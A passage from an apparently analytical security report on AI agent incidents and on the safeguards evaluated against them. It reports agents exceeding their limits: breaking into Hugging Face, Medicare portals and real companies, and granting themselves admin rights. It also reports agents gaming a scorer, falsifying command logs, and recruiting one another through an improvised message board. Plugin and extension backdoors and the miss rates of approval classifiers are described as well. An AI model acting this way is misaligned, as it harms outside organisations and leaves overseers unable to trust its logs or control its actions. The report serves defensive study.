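GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only for plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many agents were exposed. AIR's working demonstrations prove that the attack was possible, but they don't measure how many victims there were.

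AIR also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. The 2025 Cursor flaw that Wang and colleagues recreated also let a component change after approval, so the claim holds only if it is limited to marketplaces and excludes individual tool servers.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks the deceptive names, while AIR pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Google retired Gemini CLI and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity, so existing Gemini CLI installations still have the flaw.

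### The altered Claude Code extension

Six weeks later, on 29 October 2026, an attack did reach users when Cursor's extension marketplace carried a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor said the copy affected up to 5,000 users and that Anthropic had not developed it, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

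Phorion, a macOS security company, analysed the code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension's normal startup. It added the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for login over SSH, a common protocol for remote access. It then opened a connection through which the attacker could return, and set itself to run again after a reboot.

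The extension also sent the attacker details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names alone would show an attacker which developers held cloud keys and were worth pursuing first.

Remote login probably failed for most victims, because the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the SSH service. The other steps still worked, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), and removing the extension could leave the startup scripts behind. Cursor therefore advised affected developers to isolate their machines and replace every credential stored on them. It also shut down its marketplace, rebuilt it and changed its access keys.

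The source of the tampered copy is less clear. Anthropic told Microsoft, which published its own analysis, that Anthropic's systems had not been breached. Cursor said the malicious version was in its own marketplace, but Phorion reported finding it on Open VSX, a public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor and other editors. If Phorion is right, users of those other editors may also have been exposed, and Cursor's figure of 5,000 would not include them.

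The attack used Claude Code's name but did not need its model. The same method had worked before with an extension unrelated to agents. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake programming-language extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The fake ranked above the genuine extension in the registry's search results. A more cautious model would not have prevented the theft or the backdoor, because no model took part in the decision to install.

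### Attackers who already have a foothold

Some attackers break in by ordinary means and then use the victim's agent. To judge what the agent adds, let A be everything the attacker can already reach, and let P* be the agent's effective authority, as defined earlier. Control of the agent then extends the attacker's reach by

P* \ A,

which is whatever the agent can reach and the attacker can't. Malware on a developer's laptop usually runs under the same account as the coding agent, so this set may be empty. An agent with its own service identity may add a great deal.

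An agent can save an attacker work even when it provides no access the attacker lacks. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which the attacker, itself an AI agent, compromised the build pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner, and stole credentials for publishing extensions. It then published a malicious editor extension that started the coding agents on a victim's machine in their most permissive modes and prompted them to collect and send out credentials. The extension already ran with the user's permissions and could have searched the disk directly. Using the agents allowed the search to adapt to each machine, but risked a model refusing. Elsewhere in the campaign, the attacker replaced a project's agent instruction file, and Claude Code recognised the manipulation and refused to follow it.

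An attacker who hijacks an agent can also exploit users' trust in it. Trent summarises a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software provider. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole access tokens and source code once installed. The attacker then released a worm (a program that copies itself) that spread to about 100 internal repositories.

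The assistant's role in the attack was to recommend the package to developers who were used to trusting its suggestions. The attacker first had to hijack the session, and Trent's account doesn't explain how. The theft and the worm would also have worked after any other installation of the same package. Trent therefore overstates the assistant's role when he concludes that control of its suggestions was enough.

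Trent also describes related malware that adds startup commands to Claude Code's settings, much like adding a program to an operating system's startup folder. The malicious code then runs whenever a session begins, and it can keep running after the package that brought it in is removed.

An attacker who gains access to the software that manages agents can do far more than one who gains access to a single session. Paperclip is a platform that runs agents and holds their credentials. SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* reports that Oasis Research discovered a flaw that let an outsider gain administrator rights, import a malicious agent configuration and run commands on the server. The flaw was a conventional software bug, a missing permission check, but its consequences were severe because Paperclip is designed to let agents run system commands.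 The attacker could use this normal feature to take over the server and reach the credentials connected to it.

A second Paperclip flaw affected developers who ran the platform on their own computers. In that mode, the platform treated any request from the same machine as coming from an administrator. A malicious web page could exploit this through the developer's browser to gain control of the agents without stealing a password or deceiving a model.

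## When an agent goes beyond its task to reach its goal

An agent can also break into a system without an attacker directing it, because the break-in helps it finish its task. This is goal overreach, in which an agent pursues its assigned goal by means outside its scope. It differs from a mistake, in which an agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it takes a live database for a test copy. An overreaching agent may identify the target correctly and act on it anyway. One incident can involve both. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database overreached when it took a token from an unrelated file, then made a mistake about which environment the deletion would affect.

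Wang and colleagues found goal overreach in 27 of the 199 incidents in their catalogue. Of these, 21 came from AI companies' own evaluation environments, one from coding agents and none from cloud operations. The companies search their test transcripts for such behaviour, but most of their customers don't look for it, so the catalogue probably undercounts overreach in ordinary use.

In recreations of nine incidents of overreach, five current models caused harm in 21% to 45% of sessions with the hazard and in none of the control sessions. These rates are rough because each model ran only about 27 sessions with a hazard.

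### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which serves as proof of success.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes it intended to isolate from the internet and from one another. For this test, it had switched off the classifiers that its commercial products use to block dangerous cyber activity, so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test also lacked the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that its customers get. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of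 its training runs, but not in this test.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on an impossible task kept looking for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they shared an internal service with agents in other sandboxes. One of them left a request for help there, and others found it and replied.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board within three hours of the first post. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so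 most did not take part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without its usual cyber classifiers.

The agents got past the network controls, reached the internet and found Hugging Face users' credentials that someone had left exposed. OpenAI lists what they reached between 11 and 13 July:

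- They ran code on 41 production dataset servers and gained full control of at least one production machine.
- They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster and created a privileged workload in another.
- They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents went from running code on one server to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

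People had chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR's later investigation also suggests that there was no hostile intent, but it gives a different main motive.

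Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They had also concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would check how they obtained each flag. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

METR used a model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The scorer came up in 97 cases, solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and helping other agents in 21. The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, because both served the agents' aim of getting a passing score, and a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both an answer and the scoring method.

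OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Although the agents were wrong about the scorer, many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found similar statements across several runs, and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the assignment. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined anyway. This is the best evidence that the incident was overreach rather than a mistake about the target.

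A few agents held back. Some read the board and declined to take part, and one avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that as authorisation. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents adopting goals from one another without asking who had the right to set them.

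Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. These cases were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and nothing in the agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to deceive people. Even so, a company that relied on such a log to reconstruct an incident would have a false record.

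METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They caught errors in its analysis and expect that others remain. OpenAI set the period investigated, agreed the questions with METR beforehand and could remove confidential details. METR states that, except where noted, these removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. The main sequence of events is better supported than the percentages because OpenAI and METR describe it in separate reports.

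### Rebuilding the first step

Wang and colleagues tested how readily agents start coordinating on a channel nobody assigned to them. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task without a decryption key that, according to a note, had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

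Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first 62 seconds after the run began. In the control, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted. Half of those 70 also lacked a key, so the comparable figures are 11 of 35 and none of 35.

If the agents had acted independently, chance would produce a gap this large about two times in 10,000. But all 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, so their actions were not independent and the true uncertainty is greater. The result still supports the narrow claim that an advertised channel and a blocked task can be enough to start coordination.

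In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted them anyway. That prompt also included a sentence about scoring that the first run's prompt lacked, so the higher share doesn't mean the rule encouraged posting.

The replication covers only a request for help, which does no harm by itself. No agent shared a key, because none of the agents that had one opened the board. Coordination was also easier than in OpenAI's test, where the agents had to turn a service meant for software packages into a board. Wang and colleagues did not try to reproduce the break-in, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

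### Anthropic, Medicare and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says this happened in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

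The break-ins happened during hacking exercises that were not properly isolated. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes the access to a misconfigured test that should have contained only fictional targets. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. To that extent the break-ins were mistakes, because the agents thought they were attacking their assigned targets. Continuing after recognising a real company would be overreach. Paganini reports that the models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real, so "mistake" or "overreach" alone may not describe all three.

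An OpenAI agent also accessed health portals run by the Australian government, including one for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government began an investigation in September 2026. Wang and colleagues recreated the case offline, using a browser with a saved sign-in. The five models used the sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 control sessions.

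The replication is strong evidence that current models will use an available sign-in. It is weaker evidence of overreach, because the agent may have entered the area without recognising that it was off limits. The replication also can't establish whether the original agent was in a test, a training run or ordinary use, or which safeguards it had.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. METR cites the report when it notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. This makes it less likely that the behaviour comes only from how OpenAI trains its models.

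### Two assumptions about the agent

A threat model has to include an assumption about the agent itself. Goel assumes that agents are benign but fallible, meaning that they act in line with their training and instructions but can misunderstand them, make errors or follow hostile text. The alternative is to treat the agent as a possible adversary inside the system, which may work against its restrictions when they block its goal, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent can do this without malice or a secret plan.

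The choice affects which safeguards a team can count on.

| What the team relies on | If the agent is benign but fallible | If the agent is a possible adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | They prevent some errors and count as a safeguard | They help, but other safeguards must hold if the agent breaks them |
| The agent's reports and logs | They may contain errors | They count as evidence only if the agent could not have altered them |
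| The software around the agent | It works as designed | The agent may find and exploit an unknown flaw |
| Messages from other agents | They may contain errors or planted text | They may also recruit the agent into unauthorised work |
| Controls on access | Each limits the damage from an error | Several must be independent, so that one failure doesn't open everything |

The argument for Goel's assumption is that, in everyday use, most reported harm comes from agents that overlook an ordinary hazard. A team can prevent much of that harm at modest cost by removing unneeded credentials and requiring authorisation for risky operations. Goel also recommends isolated environments, complete logs of tool calls, and automatic limits on how fast and how far an agent can act. A small company would probably gain more from these steps than from preparing for an agent that discovers new software vulnerabilities.

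The Hugging Face incident violated two of Goel's assumptions. The agents knowingly left their scope, partly by exploiting flaws in the underlying systems, which his analysis excludes. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown vulnerabilities, raise their own privileges and attack security controls. It recommends overlapping, independent safeguards to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and constant testing by the organisation's own agents. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written in a personal capacity.

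The adversary assumption takes more work to apply, and a team that applies it everywhere may give up much of the benefit of using agents. The evidence for it also comes mostly from an unreleased model without production safeguards. Both assumptions call for least privilege and isolation, so a team can start with those. They differ most on logs, monitoring and unknown flaws. The extra protection is easiest to justify for agents that run for days, work in large numbers or hold production credentials, because these agents have the most opportunity to get around a restriction and can do the most harm if they succeed.

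### What test incidents show about ordinary deployments

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that capable agents don't always stay within their instructions, but not how often they exceed them in a company's daily work. The Hugging Face test differed from that work in several ways that made overreach more likely. The assignment was to hack a program, and many of the tasks were impossible. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

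The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production version of Codex, with the usual system prompt, could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. However, OpenAI was testing its own products, and it already knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied equally to all 700 attackers, would leave about seven, and in July a single agent's discovery often helped hundreds of others.

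The same behaviour has also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI traced it back to ordinary tasks in training runs in May. An agent that had to complete a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, so it tried to break into an internal service to reach them. A few days later, another agent needed a missing protein file and used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token to look for it. A third had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface could not set one. It gave itself administrator access to the machine, changed the time and received a reward for success, which would make similar behaviour more likely in future.

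Coding and operations agents often run into the same kind of obstacle, such as a broken link, a missing file or a tool that lacks a needed function. These training cases are therefore closer to company work than ExploitGym is, although they also took place without production safeguards.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's hacking exercises, or about one in 23,500, ended in access to a real organisation, but this rate can't be applied to ordinary use either. It also leaves out any overreach that stayed inside the test. OpenAI says it was already monitoring the reasoning of agents in most of its internal coding work before the incident. A count of overreach from that monitoring would give a much better estimate for company deployments than any of these tests.

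## What human approval and automatic checks catch

Agents issue harmful commands because of mistakes, planted text or overreach. Nearly all of these commands reach the harness as tool calls, which it can still refuse. Up to four checks can apply at that point: a rule the user wrote earlier, a prompt asking the user for approval, a second model that judges the request, and a trial run that shows what the command does. None of them can stop code inside a malicious extension.

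### One command at four gates

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that requests `make clean && make` after a developer asks it to remove old build files and recompile the project. They use this example because the result depends on the Makefile, a project file that defines what "clean" does. The same command could delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and version history in another.

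An allow rule compares the command with a pattern that the user approved earlier. If the developer has allowed every command that starts with `make`, the harness runs this command immediately in both projects. Rules that match a command's text can give the wrong result because the text doesn't always show what the command will do.

A permission prompt shows the developer the command before it runs. The developer knows what they asked for and can open the Makefile, so they could make a better-informed decision than a rule could. But the prompt looks the same in both projects, so a developer who doesn't open the file has no reason to refuse.

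In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow a tool call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad command, and leaves out tool outputs so that text planted in them can't reach the classifier. But if a user asks for a clean build and the agent runs `make clean`, the classifier can check that the command fits the request but can't detect that "clean" deletes the source code in this project. Even if the agent has read the Makefile, the classifier doesn't receive its contents, because they are a tool output.

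A check of effects runs the command in an environment that the harness can restore, then lists the changes before anyone commits to them. The list would include the deleted source files, so this is the only automatic gate of the four that can reliably distinguish the two projects.

In auto mode, Claude Code skips the classifier for read-only tools, commands that match the user's narrower allow rules, and file edits inside the project. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The classifier checks web requests, calls to outside tools, and other shell commands.

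### How people use permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which describe a whole job before the agent starts. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The plan rejections show that users do push back on the agent, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. Measuring how carefully users review commands requires planting dangerous ones and counting how many users refuse them.

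Many users avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

People also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work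 and stepping in when necessary.

That interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that monitoring prevents damage. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped a dangerous step, but the data don't show how many. An interruption can also come too late, as it would have at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

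On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

The agent's own questions provide another check. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can ask only about hazards it has recognised, and agents often missed the hazard in incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated.

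### How auto mode decides

In August 2026, auto mode replaced approval of each action as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file, which an outsider may have written, can't switch a user into auto mode or bypass mode.

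The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the figures count | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
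| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system tolerable to use, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for everyday accidents, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

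In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall.

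Unclear requests cause many more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests for deployment and infrastructure work. The user's aim was clear in each, but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

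Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous, so 81% doesn't represent the rate in everyday work, and they say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also ran the test by April 2026, before Anthropic made several improvements. The result is still a serious concern for operations agents, because acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, and an agent is more likely to make that mistake when the request doesn't name the target.

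### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were part of a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

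The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop reading them. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

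Willison, who named the "lethal trifecta", accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

Anthropic paid for the study and reported it while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and developers might read prompts more carefully on a system they are responsible for. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so extra care alone is unlikely to reverse the result.

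The choice of commands may matter more. A clearly dangerous command planted in an unrelated task is easier to recognise than one an overeager agent chooses as a plausible way to finish the job. The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, 83% of the real overeager actions, and only 19% of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. A catch rate is only informative alongside a false-block rate, because a gate that blocked everything would score 100%. The classifier's false-block rate on Anthropic employees' work was 0.4%, which suggests that it does not block indiscriminately, but that figure comes from a different test.

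### Flagged sessions and Apollo's retest

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

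Unlike the tester study, these sessions involved real work. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Selecting flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems tend to flag auto mode sessions for attempts that the classifier then blocked, those sessions would contain little harm and lower auto mode's rate. Anthropic would need a random sample of all sessions, or users assigned to a mode at random, to rule this out.

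Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, checked more independently whether the classifier could improve. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unshared attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the classifier to fit them. These miss rates don't apply to ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.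 The same is true of the Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, in which no attack succeeded against auto mode.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 commands

Suppose that D of N commands are dangerous, and that a gate catches a share c of the dangerous ones and blocks a share f of the harmless ones. On average, it then lets through

D(1 − c)

dangerous commands and blocks

(N − D)f

harmless ones.

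If 10 out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a proportion chosen only for illustration, a person who caught them at the testers' rate of 13.6% would miss about 8.6. A classifier that caught 89% would miss about 1.1. The classifier would miss 1.7 at its miss rate for real overeager actions and 8.1 at its rate for ambiguous tasks, which is hardly better than the testers.

A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands lets through an average of 1.1 out of ten, which is still a considerable risk if one command can delete a production database. If the classifier judges each command independently, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

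At a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would also block about 40 harmless commands, which would make up roughly four in five of its approximately 49 blocks. The number of blocks alone therefore isn't enough to establish that the classifier is doing useful work, although Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, as a sign that it is.

A false block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or stops if there is no user interface. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run of 5,000 harmless calls would average 20 false blocks, so false blocks alone could stop a very long unattended job. The rate may also be higher at other companies, because by default the classifier trusts only the current repository and treats a company's own servers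 and storage as external until someone lists them in the settings.

At five seconds each, 10,000 approval prompts would take almost 14 hours to answer. Users reject 3% of prompts, or about 300 here, so nearly all the rejected commands would be harmless in the sense used in this example. Some of those rejections would still be useful, because a harmless command can be a poor way to do the job.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, even in auto mode. This is sensible if the reviewer sees few prompts and has time to check the target. But a team can't assume that people will check a rare prompt carefully, because testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session, when they had had little chance to tire of prompts.

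### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences in about half of the incidents they rebuilt, using measures that the incident reports described or that companies had adopted as fixes. For 25 of the defended incidents, they also wrote an adapted version to get around the defence. The table shows totals across the sessions of all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adapted versions |
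|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Data-flow tracking records where data came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with the data. This directly addresses leaks, but it should help less when an agent deletes the wrong database, because the deletion needn't move any data.

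The effect of instructions and labels depended heavily on the model. With this defence, the two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in at most 7% of sessions, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in more than a quarter. Checks on tool calls worked more evenly across the models, but they lost much of their effect in the adapted versions because many depended on the form of an action, which can change without reducing the harm.

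Confirmation looks perfect here because the simulated user never got tired and approved only actions that the task had asked for. In Anthropic's study, human testers approved most of the dangerous commands, evidently without checking every action against the task. The simulated user's result shows what confirmation can achieve when the reviewer checks every action this way.

Requiring confirmation may also stop agents from finishing some tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna finished the user's task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 sessions without a defence (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that Luna waited at the confirmation prompt, or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The sessions with and without confirmation covered different sets of incidents, and Luna's gap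 could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that confirmation reduces completion.

GPT-5.6 Luna finished 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with checks on tool calls, both higher shares than without a defence. Those groups may just have had easier tasks, since the defences presumably didn't make the model more capable.

### Judging a command by its effects

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues presented Caper, a system that decides whether to allow a command after observing what it does. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network switched off and withholds the output from the agent. It writes a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any credentials the command read. A model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the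 agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command starts a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin would be a mistake.

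| System | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes after each command | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison within Claude Code is the most informative because it changed only the method of approval and kept the same agent and approving model. YoloFS did worse than Caper because it left the agent to undo its own damage, which is impossible once a credential has been sent out.

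The trial run helped most by reducing false blocks. Without its report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it received the effects observed in the trial run, it blocked 1.0% of the twins. Apparently, a model that can only guess a command's effects has to block much harmless work to be safe.

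These figures come from a version of auto mode that differs from the one Anthropic sells. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. They ran each task only once. The tasks with hidden harm suit a system that observes effects, and the gain on SABER, which other researchers designed, is smaller but still large.

Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%, and the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. Caper is fast and cheap to run. A typical decision takes 3.2 seconds, and the cost per task rises from $0.017 to $0.019 when the model receives the report.

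Caper's main limitation is that it can undo only changes inside the container. Wu and colleagues therefore switch off the network during the trial, so the trial can't show what a request would do to a remote system. At PocketOS, Caper could have reported an attempt to contact Railway, but not what the deletion would remove. Caper also checks only shell commands, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. It is therefore better suited to a coding agent that works on local files than to an operations agent whose commands mostly change remote databases and cloud accounts.

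## How isolation, narrow credentials and backups limit damage

A team can limit what an agent can reach or destroy, so that a harmful command fails or does little damage even if the model chooses it and every approval check lets it through. Each restriction blocks only some ways of causing harm. For example, a sandbox on a laptop doesn't stop an agent from using a valid cloud token to delete a database, because the deletion happens on the provider's computers.

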